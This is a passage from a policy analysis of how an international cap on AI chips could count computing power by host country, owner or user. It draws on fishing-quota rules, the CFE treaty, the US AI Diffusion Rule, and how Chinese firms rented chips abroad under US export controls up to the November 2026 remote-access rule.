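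Most of the boats that missed the landing target gave up quota instead. The quota they gave up was worth about £3.2 million a year, or 4% of the value landed abroad. Small boats could use only about half of what they received, because some of the fish lived too far out or were not worth catching in small amounts.

England has since tightened the condition. Under the British government's *Economic link guidance*, as updated in April 2024, a boat must land 70% of its quota catch in Britain, have British residents work 70% of its crew days, or hand over quota. It can also combine these. Without the crew option, the formula is:

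quota owed = value of annual landings × (70% − share landed in Britain) × 20%

A boat that lands its whole catch abroad and employs no British residents therefore owes 14% of the catch's value, up from about 8% under the old rule. Defra's proposed rate would have come to 21%.

Scotland went further in 2023 by removing the crew and spending options. According to the Scottish Government's *Review of the Amended Economic Link License Condition*, boats must now land 55% of eight key species in Scotland or give up quota worth 26% of the shortfall. The review found that all the owners in one interviewed group had started landing a larger share in Scotland, even though mackerel and herring fetched more in Norway. Interviews with a few owners can't show how much landings changed overall, but they suggest that a strict link can affect where businesses operate, even if it doesn't affect who owns them.

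B could attach a similar condition to its chip allowance, such as requiring companies to rent to local users half of any computing power that counts toward B's cap, or to place the chips in B. Under the owner rule, the location requirement would bring data centers to B that A's firms would otherwise have built in A. B would benefit more from the arrangement, but C would gain nothing, because A's firms would still be using B's allowance.

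### Remedies and their effect on siting

An agreement could set one ceiling for the whole alliance. If the joint ceiling were 140, A and B would comply under either rule, with a combined 120 under the host rule and 130 under the owner rule. A would no longer be over its cap, and no one would have to arrange a sale to make it comply. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe set ceilings for groups of states in this way. The Kyoto Protocol also allowed countries to share a target. The EU's fifteen members at the time promised a joint cut of 8% and divided it among themselves, so Luxembourg had to cut its emissions by 28% while Portugal could raise its own by 27%. If the group missed its target, each country was responsible for its own part.

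A joint ceiling would still allow pooling, but C would know from the start what it was agreeing to, and negotiators could set the ceiling below 140 to remove slack. Under the host rule, a joint ceiling would also end the incentive to build in B just because B has room. Firms would build wherever in the alliance a data center was most valuable, probably in A if A could connect sites to power sooner. B might then want a guaranteed share for its own firms. N would be as attractive as before.

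Deciding which countries belong to the alliance would be difficult. B might have a defense treaty with A but buy its chips and sell its exports elsewhere, and A could build close ties with a country outside any formal alliance. Every change of government in a borderline country could reopen the question of whether it belongs.

A limit on unused allowance would reduce how much of B's allowance A could use. Suppose no member's cap could exceed its latest count by more than 10%. Under the host rule, B's cap would fall from 40 to 33, and A's firms could build 3 more units there instead of 10. Under the owner rule, B's cap would fall to 11, so A's firms could sell only 1 unit to B's companies, and A would still be 19 over its cap.

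But B would then have a reason to fill its allowance before the limit took effect, and the quickest way would be to invite A's firms in. The limit could cause a rush to build in allied countries, followed by a shift to N once those countries reached their limits. A country with almost no chips today would also have little reason to join an agreement that let it grow by only a tenth at a time.

Counting by effective control deals with pooling most directly. The 20 units that A's firms sold and rented back would still count toward A's total if those firms decided how the chips were used. A's total would return to 120, and A would have to retire 20 units or give up control of them. As under the owner rule, building in B or N would not lower A's total.

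Fishing rules show how hard it is to establish who has control. The European Court of Justice let Britain require that boats be managed from within the country, but said it could not turn away a boat because its British office took orders from a head office in another member state. A test based on where the managers work would therefore not identify who gives them instructions. For chips, control under the agreement would have to depend on who can decide which programs run, who can end the lease and who gets the machines when it expires.

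Governments may not have this information. Britain stopped keeping details of the shareholders behind its fishing boats after it changed its registration rules in 1993. According to Parallel Parliament, when a member of Parliament asked how many foreign-owned boats had fished British quota in 2019, the environment department could not give a number because the regulator had no data on their ultimate owners. A chip agreement that counted by control would need a register of owners and leases from the start, with a duty to report every change.

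## How data centers moved as US chip export rules changed

Fishing quotas and tax inversions show how companies respond to rules about nationality, but the best evidence about AI chips comes from American export controls. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced chips from Chinese companies. It first restricted chips mainly by destination, then added restrictions based on the buyer in late 2023 and on the user in November 2026. These criteria roughly match the host, owner and user rules, so Chinese companies' responses suggest what firms might do under a cap.

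This history is only a rough guide to how firms would respond to a cap, because under export controls one country restricts sales to a rival and nobody counts any country's total. A Chinese company has no quota to use up and can't buy another firm's, so quota has no price. An American firm under a host-based cap would compare that price with the cost of a foreign site, which is about $11,000 per chip if the site opens a year late. A Chinese firm has had to choose between going abroad, using weaker chips and breaking American law, and would probably accept much higher costs than that. The history therefore shows how firms get around a rule, but not how many would do so at a given price.

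A government may be content to let its own firms get around a cap, but the United States has wanted its export controls to be effective. It also has unusual power to enforce them, since American companies design most advanced AI chips.

### Controls by destination, then by headquarters

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China. It also restricted sales of items for supercomputers and of chip-making equipment. Whether a chip shipment needed a license depended mainly on its destination. A shipment to Shanghai needed one, while the same shipment to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore generally did not.

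Chip makers responded by designing weaker chips for China that stayed just within the limits. By early 2025 they had legally shipped more than a million of these, including Nvidia's H20, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. A cap measured in computing power would not encourage such designs.

Chinese companies could still buy the best chips for use in another country until a BIS rule took effect on November 17, 2023. The rule required a license to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, even if the company itself was somewhere else. It also covers Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, but China matters most for AI chips. At the same time, BIS extended the destination test to a few dozen more countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, but not Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand.

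The 2023 rule worked much like an owner rule based on the owner's ultimate parent company. A Chinese firm could no longer get chips through a subsidiary in Johor, but the rule did not apply if the firm rented chips that another company had bought.

### Renting instead of buying

Renting was legal because BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian or Japanese company could therefore buy Nvidia's chips, install them in its own country and rent them to a Chinese developer without a license. A data center executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the latest hardware, TechSpot reports.

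Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, gives several examples. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, has used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent, the Chinese internet company, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Blackwell chips. That is $80,000 per chip, well above the $44,000 to $49,000 that a GB200 costs with its share of the server, although the rent also covers the building, power and staff.

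These deals vary greatly in size. Tan points out that 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. Tencent's 15,000 chips are equivalent to roughly 35,000 H100s, or about 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

The companies that lease computing power to Chinese firms come from many countries. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report on Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power. Its Chinese customers reportedly include ByteDance and Tencent, and Tencent is to use 6,000 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. If Nscale owns those chips, they would count toward Indonesia's total under a host rule, the United Kingdom's under an owner rule and China's under a user rule.

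BIS could have stopped much of this renting earlier by attaching conditions about rentals to its export licenses. Tan suggests that it held back partly because rentals kept Chinese developers in the market for American technology, gave the US government some view of what they were doing, and let it threaten to cut them off later. Because renting abroad grew while the government tolerated it, that growth doesn't show that the government would have failed to stop it if it had tried.

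### Doubt about the headquarters rule

For about a year, it was unclear whether Chinese companies abroad still needed a license to buy chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US issued in January 2025 to cap exports to most countries, had absorbed the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new rule, exporters began to ask whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed too.

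On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement had applied all along to every destination outside the United States, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Legitimate data center operators could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

Quartz (2026) reports concern that Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Blackwell chips without a license. If many did, Chinese companies own some of the computing they use in Southeast Asia rather than renting it. The episode also shows that changing one rule can reopen a gap in another. A chip agreement that members revised every few years would run the same risk.

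While the headquarters rule was in doubt, the United States relaxed the destination test. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed case by case any application to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Exporters must show that the sales don't leave American buyers short, and the chips must undergo independent testing in the United States. This might have brought some computing back to China, but Tan describes Beijing's response as lukewarm. The Chinese government has pressed its technology companies to use domestic chips and has reportedly considered its own import restrictions. A company that rented Nvidia chips abroad didn't need to import them, so it may have been avoiding limits set by both governments.

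### How much computing Chinese firms use abroad

No public register lists the tenants of Southeast Asian data centers. Garcia Herrero estimates from known owners and tenants that 32% of the live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. Malaysia and Thailand are each above 45%. These figures cover all kinds of data centers, not just those with AI chips, and they combine sites that Chinese companies own with sites they rent. They indicate roughly how much the region depends on Chinese business, but no one could use them to apply an owner rule or a user rule.

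Garcia Herrero also cites estimates that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% by 2027, and that about two-thirds of the rental demand is for Southeast Asia. The 23% and 32% figures come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, the institute put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including 1 million abroad, and forecast 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million abroad. The 2026 numbers work out to about 22% rather than 23%, presumably because the published figures are rounded.

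The total covers Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rentals, and each part is uncertain. Taken at face value, the institute's numbers give China 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 if chips are counted by user and about 3.6 million if they are counted by host country, assuming that everything except the rentals is in China. By 2027 the two counts would be 8.8 million and 6 million. An owner rule would also leave out the rented chips, since they belong to someone else. The institute expected about 65% of the 2027 total to come from American-designed chips. If all the rented chips are American designs, roughly half of China's American computing power would be abroad, and the other half would have entered China through legal sales or smuggling.

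Smuggling is the other main response to the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). OpenAI's Abilene site runs about 50,000 GB200s per 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts could run about 750,000 of them. So not all barred companies turned to renting, but renting was the legal way to get the best chips.

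### Land, power and Singapore's limits

Data centers would have spread through Southeast Asia even without export controls. Singapore, long the region's main hub, stopped approving new ones in 2019 because of the land and electricity they use, and since 2022 it has allowed only limited additions. Companies looked instead to nearby Johor, where land and power are cheaper. The pause began three years before the first American controls on AI chips, so the controls can't have caused the initial move to Johor.

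American companies have also invested heavily in the region. Tan puts the AI investments of the large US cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. But he expects much of the region's new computing power to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, over a third of all approved investment. Across all industries, American investors accounted for about RM60 billion and Chinese for about RM38 billion. Some of the new capacity runs social media and online shopping, which need to be fairly close to their users.

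The amount of construction is a poor guide to who will use the data centers. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis counted about 3 gigawatts of data centers under development in Malaysia, as much as Meta had worldwide a year earlier, and argued that only AI could need so much power in one place. That is plausible, but American developers need AI data centers too. Plans for power are an even weaker guide. In November 2026 a Malaysian minister put the maximum demand of the country's 117 data centers at about 23.5 gigawatts, but a former project manager told Mustaffa that operators sign up for far more electricity than they need at first, because fixing the price early can be worth more than the penalty for not using it.

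The clearest sign that the controls mattered is that model training moved to Southeast Asia. A Chinese developer doesn't need to be near users there to train a model, and ChinaTalk estimates that construction is cheaper in China than in the United States. But Chinese developers could not easily get Nvidia's best chips in China. The export controls are therefore the most likely reason Alibaba and ByteDance train models in the region. They are a weaker explanation for sites that serve TikTok's users, which ByteDance might have built there anyway.

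The sequence of events supports the conclusion that after the United States restricted chips by location and then by ownership, Chinese firms that could afford it rented them from foreign owners in other countries. This matters for a cap because neither counting chips by host country nor counting them by owner would have attributed those rented chips to China. It is much less certain how much of Southeast Asia's data center construction would have gone ahead without the Chinese firms.

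### The rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS filed a rule that it said was meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, explains how the rule works.

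BIS does not license the rental contracts themselves. Instead, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's is in China, and the rule treats the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau in the same way. Significant means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules:

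TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × length of each operation in bits

An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Around 300 GB200s would too, and at Abilene's ratio of power to chips they would need only 0.6 megawatts. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia total more than seven times the threshold, and Tencent's in Japan more than forty times. Garcia Herrero concludes that the rule covers almost any AI data center with Chinese customers.

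Several provisions deal with ways of staying under the threshold or outside the rule:

- **Linked data centers.** An operator can't keep a Chinese customer under the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings. Computing power counts together if the sites are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system.
- **Changes of use.** A data center might buy chips for Malaysian customers and rent them to a Chinese company a year later. The operator then needs a license for the change, even if it had no part in the original export.
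- **Chips inside other products.** Under many US export rules, a foreign-made product with only a small share of American parts is exempt. That exemption does not apply here, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign server.

The rule is less strict about services that were already running. Data centers that were providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips is a serious threat to an operator that has to replace its chips every few years. It can't switch to another supplier of equally good chips, because the rule applies to everyone who exports them. The rule also exempts commercial recommenders, presumably systems like the one that chooses which videos TikTok shows, which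 may spare some of ByteDance's sites.

A separate part of the rule returns to the destination test. Any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a license, whoever will use them. *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, says BIS chose these countries because of an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Buyers with a headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, although the exporter has to report the sale. Shipments already in transit have until December 21 to arrive.

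The table shows when a license was required for the most advanced chips, leaving aside the short life of the AI Diffusion Rule.

| Location, owner and user of the chips | From October 2022 | From November 2023 | From November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In Malaysia, owned by a Chinese company's subsidiary | No | Yes | Yes |
| In Malaysia, owned by a Malaysian company and rented to a Chinese one | No | No | Yes |
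| In Malaysia, owned and used by a Malaysian company | No | No | Yes |
| In Malaysia, owned and used by an American company | No | No | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
| In Malaysia, owned by an American company and rented to a Chinese one | No | No | Yes, above the threshold |
| In Japan, owned by a Japanese company and rented to a Chinese one | No | No | Yes, above the threshold |
| In the United States, owned by an American company and rented to a Chinese one | No | No | No |

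The new restrictions affect some companies with no connection to China. A Malaysian hospital group that wants chips for its own research now needs a license, while an American company next door does not. A test based only on who uses the chips would have spared the hospital group, but BIS would have had to rely on exporters and operators to identify the users. By adding a destination test for the countries it trusts least, BIS made itself less vulnerable to mistakes about who the users were, but put a greater burden on local buyers.

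### The first weeks under the new rule

The rule had been in force for just over two weeks by December 5, so it has mostly affected orders, contracts and financing so far. A few days before BIS filed the rule, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve computing power abroad while they still could, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

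The most visible effect is a reported pause in deliveries. *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers built around its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there not to expect their orders. The report relies on three unnamed people, and Nvidia declined to comment. The pause may last only until the companies have worked out how to comply.

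By early December, SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is about ten times the value of Tencent's deal in Japan. Mustaffa quotes a property consultant in Johor who says investors have become more selective but have not left, and that projects with mainly Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. The former project manager thought up to half of the capacity that companies in Southeast Asia have signed for might never appear. He is a single anonymous source, so his figure is best read as a sign of the mood in the industry.

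Garcia Herrero expects owners with Chinese links to lose the most, because their main tenants need licenses and the exemption for American companies does not help them. DayOne and another operator, Bridge, together hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. American private equity firms own four of those ten, and all four owners are considering a sale, perhaps for less than they had hoped.

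Banks in the region are also exposed, having provided 31% of the $48 billion in syndicated loans for Southeast Asian data centers since 2023. A country outside a chip agreement would face a similar risk if it borrowed to build data centers for companies avoiding a cap. Those data centers would depend on a gap in the rules that the agreement's members could close long before the loans were repaid.

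The Malaysian government has gone along with the US restrictions. Shortly after the rule took effect, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, along with six related firms. Malaysia's trade ministry then had the country's investment agency tell data center operators not to rent space or provide services to any of the seven. Malaysia needs American chips and investors, so a dispute with the United States would hurt it more than losing a few tenants. A host country with its own supply of chips might have reacted differently.

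It is unclear where the displaced work will go. SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese developers may bring training back to China and run finished models abroad. Based on costs alone, one would expect the opposite, because training is the easiest work to do far from users. One possible reason is that a company can run inference in many small, unconnected data centers, each below the threshold of 760 H100s, but needs thousands of connected chips to train a large model.

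Training in China would also be slower. Garcia Herrero reports that two leading Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform about 55% to 75% below the H100. Their designers also compete with phone and car makers for production at SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer. Some of the training would therefore probably not move, at least for a while, because China would have too few chips to do it.

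Chinese companies could also look for hosts outside the five listed countries, but the rental rule applies everywhere. Deals in Japan are already under review, and ByteDance's data centers in Finland may be affected.

Other tenants may move into the buildings in Johor. If American cloud companies do, Malaysia could end up with as many chips as it would have had anyway, but the owners and users would be American instead of Malaysian, British or Chinese. Two of the signs Garcia Herrero suggests watching, Malaysia's server imports and whether American cloud companies take over the empty space, would help distinguish this from a real decline in construction.

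The rule could also change before its effects are clear. The trade truce between the United States and China ends on January 10, 2027, and BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19. China also has leverage. In 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, which are needed for strong magnets, after the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year.

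### Renting inside the United States

The last row of the table shows the largest remaining gap. Export controls apply to chips that leave the United States, so BIS has little power over an American company that installs them in Texas and rents them to a Chinese developer. Six months before the new rule, Tan predicted that closing only the foreign route would encourage Chinese companies to rent from data centers in the United States instead.

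They seem to have used that route less so far, although the evidence is limited. Tan thinks the most likely reason is that American intelligence agencies have more power to collect information inside the United States. US law lets them obtain data about foreigners abroad from US cloud providers. A developer that wants to keep its training methods secret may prefer slower chips in China to faster ones in Texas. It might accept the risk for less sensitive work, such as running a shopping assistant.

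Congress could close both routes by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat remote use of controlled chips as an export wherever the chips are. Cloud companies in the United States would then also have to check their customers. The House of Representatives had passed a version by May 2026, but the bill was still not law in mid-November.

The US government might also choose to let Chinese companies keep renting computing power from American cloud companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, models a scenario in which Washington directs Chinese demand to the large American cloud companies. The United States would then have 7 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027 and 3 to 5 times as much by 2030, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production. In another scenario, the United States strictly enforces the controls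 on rentals and smuggling and stops licensing H200 sales to China, and the 2027 ratio would be 12 instead of 6.

These ratios compare the chips located in the United States with the chips available to Chinese firms anywhere. They count the United States by host and China by user, so a chip in Texas that a Chinese company rents counts for both countries. Under a cap, negotiators would have to decide which country it counts toward. If they chose the host rule, every such rental would use up part of the American allowance. Once the United States reached its cap, its government would have to decide whether to let Chinese customers compete with American developers for the chips allowed under it.

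## Rules that count both host and owner

Negotiators could include several tests in a cap, as the US government now does in its export rules. If the tests covered both host and owner, a firm should gain little by changing only one of them.

### Four ways to combine host and owner

The simplest method is to count each chip toward both its host country and its owner's home country. A chip located in its owner's home country counts once. In the four-country example, A's count is 120, made up of the 90 units at home and the 30 its firms own abroad. B's count is 30 and C's is 80. These counts add up to 230, although members host or own only 210 units between them, because the 20 units that A's firms own in B count toward both A and B.

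An agreement could also give each country two ceilings, one for the chips its firms own and one for the chips it hosts. A's units in B would count toward A's ownership ceiling and B's hosting ceiling. A count to both, by contrast, puts a country's owned and hosted chips under a single cap. If B's firms bought 15 units in N, a count to both would put B at 45, over its cap of 40. With two ceilings of 40, B would comply, because it would own 25 and host 30.

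A rule could also count chips by owner and limit the share that firms may place abroad. Counting by owner already removes the reward for moving chips, so the limit targets moves that firms make for other reasons, such as cheap power, and that put chips beyond the reach of the agreement's inspectors. Suppose no more than 7% of a country's chips may be in any one outside country. A's firms have 8% of theirs in N, slightly over the limit, but C's firms have 25% there and would have to bring more than 14 of their 20 units home.

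Finally, a host-first rule would count a chip toward its host country if that country is a member, and toward the owner's country if it isn't. A's total would be the 90 units at home plus its 10 in N, or exactly 100. The 20 units in B would count only toward B. No chip would count twice, and the only ones left out would be the 5 that N's own firms have in N.

| | A | B | C | Sum of counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
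| Cap | 100 | 40 | 80 | 220 |
| Count to both | 120 | 30 | 80 | 230 |
| Two ceilings: owned | 120 | 10 | 80 | 210 |
| Two ceilings: hosted | 90 | 30 | 60 | 180 |
| Owner count with limits abroad | 120 | 10 | 80 | 210 |
| Host-first | 100 | 30 | 80 | 210 |

### Which escapes remain

The next table shows whether a step by A's firms would free up room under A's cap or keep new chips out of A's count, assuming both of A's ceilings are 100.

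| Step by A's firms | Count to both | Two ceilings | Owner count with limits abroad | Host-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build in N instead of A and keep the chips | No | Hosting ceiling only | No | No |
| Build in B instead of A and keep the chips | No | Hosting ceiling only | No | Yes, while B has room |
| Sell chips in A to a company from N and rent them back | No | Ownership ceiling only | Yes | No |
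| Sell chips in B to a company from B and rent them back | Yes | Ownership ceiling only | Yes, while B has room | They already count to B |
| Sell chips in N to a company from N and rent them back | Yes | Ownership ceiling only | Yes | Yes |
| Rent new chips that a company from N owns in N | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The main way around the host rule is to build in N while keeping ownership of the chips. This doesn't help A under any of the four rules that count both host and owner. Under separate ceilings for hosting and ownership, building in N does free up hosting room, but A already has 10 units of hosting room to spare and is over its ownership ceiling.

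Selling is harder to stop. When each unit counts toward both its host and its owner, a unit in A leaves A's count only if it is both moved and sold, because A still hosts it after a sale. A unit abroad needs only a foreign owner. If A's firms sold their 20 units in B to B's companies and rented them back, A's count would fall to 100. B's would stay at 30, since B already counts those units as their host. A would comply, and its firms would have as much computing power as before.

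Two ceilings can also allow A's firms to sell units that stay in A. The firms could sell 20 of their 90 domestic units to a company from N and rent them back, which would bring A's owned count down to 100. They could then rent another 10 units that the same company installed in A. This would raise A's hosted count to 100, putting both counts at their ceilings.

If the agreement counted chips to both countries, getting a planned domestic chip out of A's count would cost a firm roughly $17,500 by the earlier estimates, with $11,000 for a year's delay abroad and $6,500 for a sale and leaseback. Under the host-first rule, it would cost $11,000 for a site in B until B was full, and $17,500 after that. An owner count with limits abroad does no better than the plain owner rule, because a firm can still arrange a sale and leaseback at home at a cost of $6,500 per chip.

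### Adding the user

The last row of the table shows the gap that Chinese developers used in Southeast Asia. If a company from N buys 15 new units, installs them in N and rents them to A's firms, neither the host nor the owner is a member, so no combination of host and owner rules will count the units. Members could refuse to supply N with chips. Otherwise they need a rule that counts units by who uses them, at least for units that the other rules miss. If members applied this rule after the host-first rule, the 15 units would count toward A's total because no other member counts them, and A would have 115.

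A government can apply this rule by collecting information from customers. The operator in N has no duty to share its records with A, but A can order its own firms, which have contracts and invoices, to report how much they rent and from whom. Where there is a chain of tenants, the agreement would have to define which one is the user. The natural choice is the tenant that decides which programs run, although A may have trouble identifying it when the tenants in between are foreign.

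Rented amounts also change constantly. An average over the year would treat 60 units rented for three months the same as 15 units rented for twelve, but a developer can train a much larger model in three months with 60 units than with 15. An agreement meant to limit large training runs would do better to count the peak amount rented. It would also need a threshold, as in the American rule of November 2026, so that members wouldn't have to track every university that rents a few chips for a weekend.

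Whether to count inference is a harder choice. Under the conditions BIS set in the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, approved data center companies could not train the most advanced models for customers headquartered outside the United States and its close allies, but could let those customers run finished models. A chip cap that also exempted inference would be easier to enforce, because A's government would not have to find out who answered each chatbot query. But A's firms could then serve their customers from rented chips in N and use all their own chips for training.

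Even a full user rule would miss a company from N that trains its own model and sells access to it in A, because that company is the user of the chips and A's firms are only buying a service. Founders in A who wanted more computing power than the cap allowed could start such a company in N.

### Two ceilings for the same tank

Thirty countries once agreed to count weapons by both owner and host. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) was meant to update the 1990 treaty, which had set ceilings for two groups of states, one of which had since dissolved. The agreement gave each country a national ceiling for the weapons it held and a territorial ceiling for those in its territory. An American tank in Germany would have counted toward both the American national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling.

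The territorial ceilings covered tanks, other armored vehicles and artillery. National ceilings also covered combat aircraft and attack helicopters, which can cross a border in minutes. Host and owner shared responsibility for the territorial ceiling, since each country had to limit both the foreign weapons it admitted and the weapons it stationed elsewhere. The owner also needed the host's explicit consent before stationing weapons there.

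Several other provisions dealt with problems that a chip cap would have:

- Every covered weapon in the treaty area had to count toward some party's national ceiling, and a party could transfer weapons there only to another party. The same rule for chips would forbid A's firms to sell units in A or B to a company from N.
- A country could raise a ceiling only if another country lowered its own by as much. For ground weapons, the increase over five years was generally limited to 20% of the ceiling, with a minimum and a maximum in numbers. On that model, A could take over 20 units of B's allowance in five years, but C would know about it and the members' total would stay the same.
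- A country that lowered its ceiling unilaterally gave no one else the right to raise theirs, so unused allowance could disappear for good.
- A host could exceed its territorial ceiling for exercises and temporary deployments, normally by up to 153 tanks and in exceptional circumstances by 459.

Both kinds of ceiling applied only between the Atlantic and the Urals, so a tank in Texas or Siberia counted toward neither. Some European countries were also outside the treaty. In a statement reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, the Russian parliament complained of "grey areas", mainly Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, where NATO might station troops and weapons outside the treaty's limits. These countries were in N's position, though the adapted treaty would have let them apply to join.

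The adapted treaty never entered into force, because all thirty countries had to ratify it and only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine approved it. At the signing in Istanbul, Russia had promised to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. NATO members refused to ratify until it did so, while Russia maintained that the promises were separate from the treaty. By the end of 2007 Russia had left most of its bases in Georgia but still had troops in Moldova. That December it suspended its part in the original treaty, and in 2023 it withdrew altogether.

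The dispute was about forces stationed in countries that wanted them to leave, not about whether one tank could count under two ceilings. So the text is good evidence that governments can write and sign such a rule, but there is no record of how the rule would have worked. The negotiators also had an easier task in one respect than they would with chips. Governments own their tanks and don't sell them to holding companies and rent them back, so the treaty didn't need a test for who the real owner was.

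### The AI Diffusion Rule

The only national ceilings any government has written for AI chips also combined host and owner, though in a different way. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States and 18 close allies faced no national ceiling, and countries under a US arms embargo could get almost nothing. Each of the remaining countries had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A country could double this through an agreement with the US government, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS would normally grant licenses up to the allocation and normally refuse them beyond it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, so the allocation was not an absolute limit.

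A chip's owner determined whether it counted toward the host country's allocation. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* states that ordinary licensed exports counted, but exports to approved companies did not. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could get approval valid in most of the world. Companies from other non-embargoed countries could apply for approval in one country at a time and, if approved, received their own allocation there. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put that allocation at up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times what the host country could import under ordinary licenses.

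For companies with the worldwide approval, location mattered again. The text of the rule contains three limits:

- They could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies.
- They could place no more than 7% in any single country outside that group.
- American companies could place no more than 50% outside the United States.

The total included every advanced chip owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so a transfer within the corporate group would not have changed it. An American company with a million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 outside the allied group, with no more than 70,000 in any one of those countries. That limit was higher than Malaysia's whole allocation for licensed buyers. To place all 250,000, the company would have needed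 sites in at least four of these countries. According to the White House, one aim was to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States.

Percentage limits like these encourage companies to build at home, because each new chip there raises the number they may place abroad. The limits also favor large owners. A company with 200,000 H100-equivalents could have put only 14,000 in any one country outside the group, which may be too few to justify a site. The 50% limit was looser, and few companies would have come near it if about one in six American-owned chips is abroad, as the rough estimate from Richardson and colleagues' data suggests.

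A company that used the worldwide approval to move chips between countries had to tell BIS 60 days beforehand. Approved companies also had to submit a chip count for each facility every February and August, including chips they had lost, moved or resold. A treaty could adopt these duties almost unchanged, but its members could impose them on data centers in N only if they controlled the chip supply.

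Industry and allied governments protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. One complaint was that the allocation ignored a country's size, so India received the same as Iceland. The rule also split the European Union, whose members trade freely, into ten countries without a ceiling and seventeen with one. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* describes the approved companies as mainly the large American cloud providers, whose smaller and foreign competitors would have been subject to the country ceilings.

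No company ever had to comply with the allocations or the percentages. Two days before compliance was due to begin on May 15, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The AI Diffusion Rule legally remained in place until November 2026, when BIS rescinded most of it in the same document that introduced the controls on remote access.

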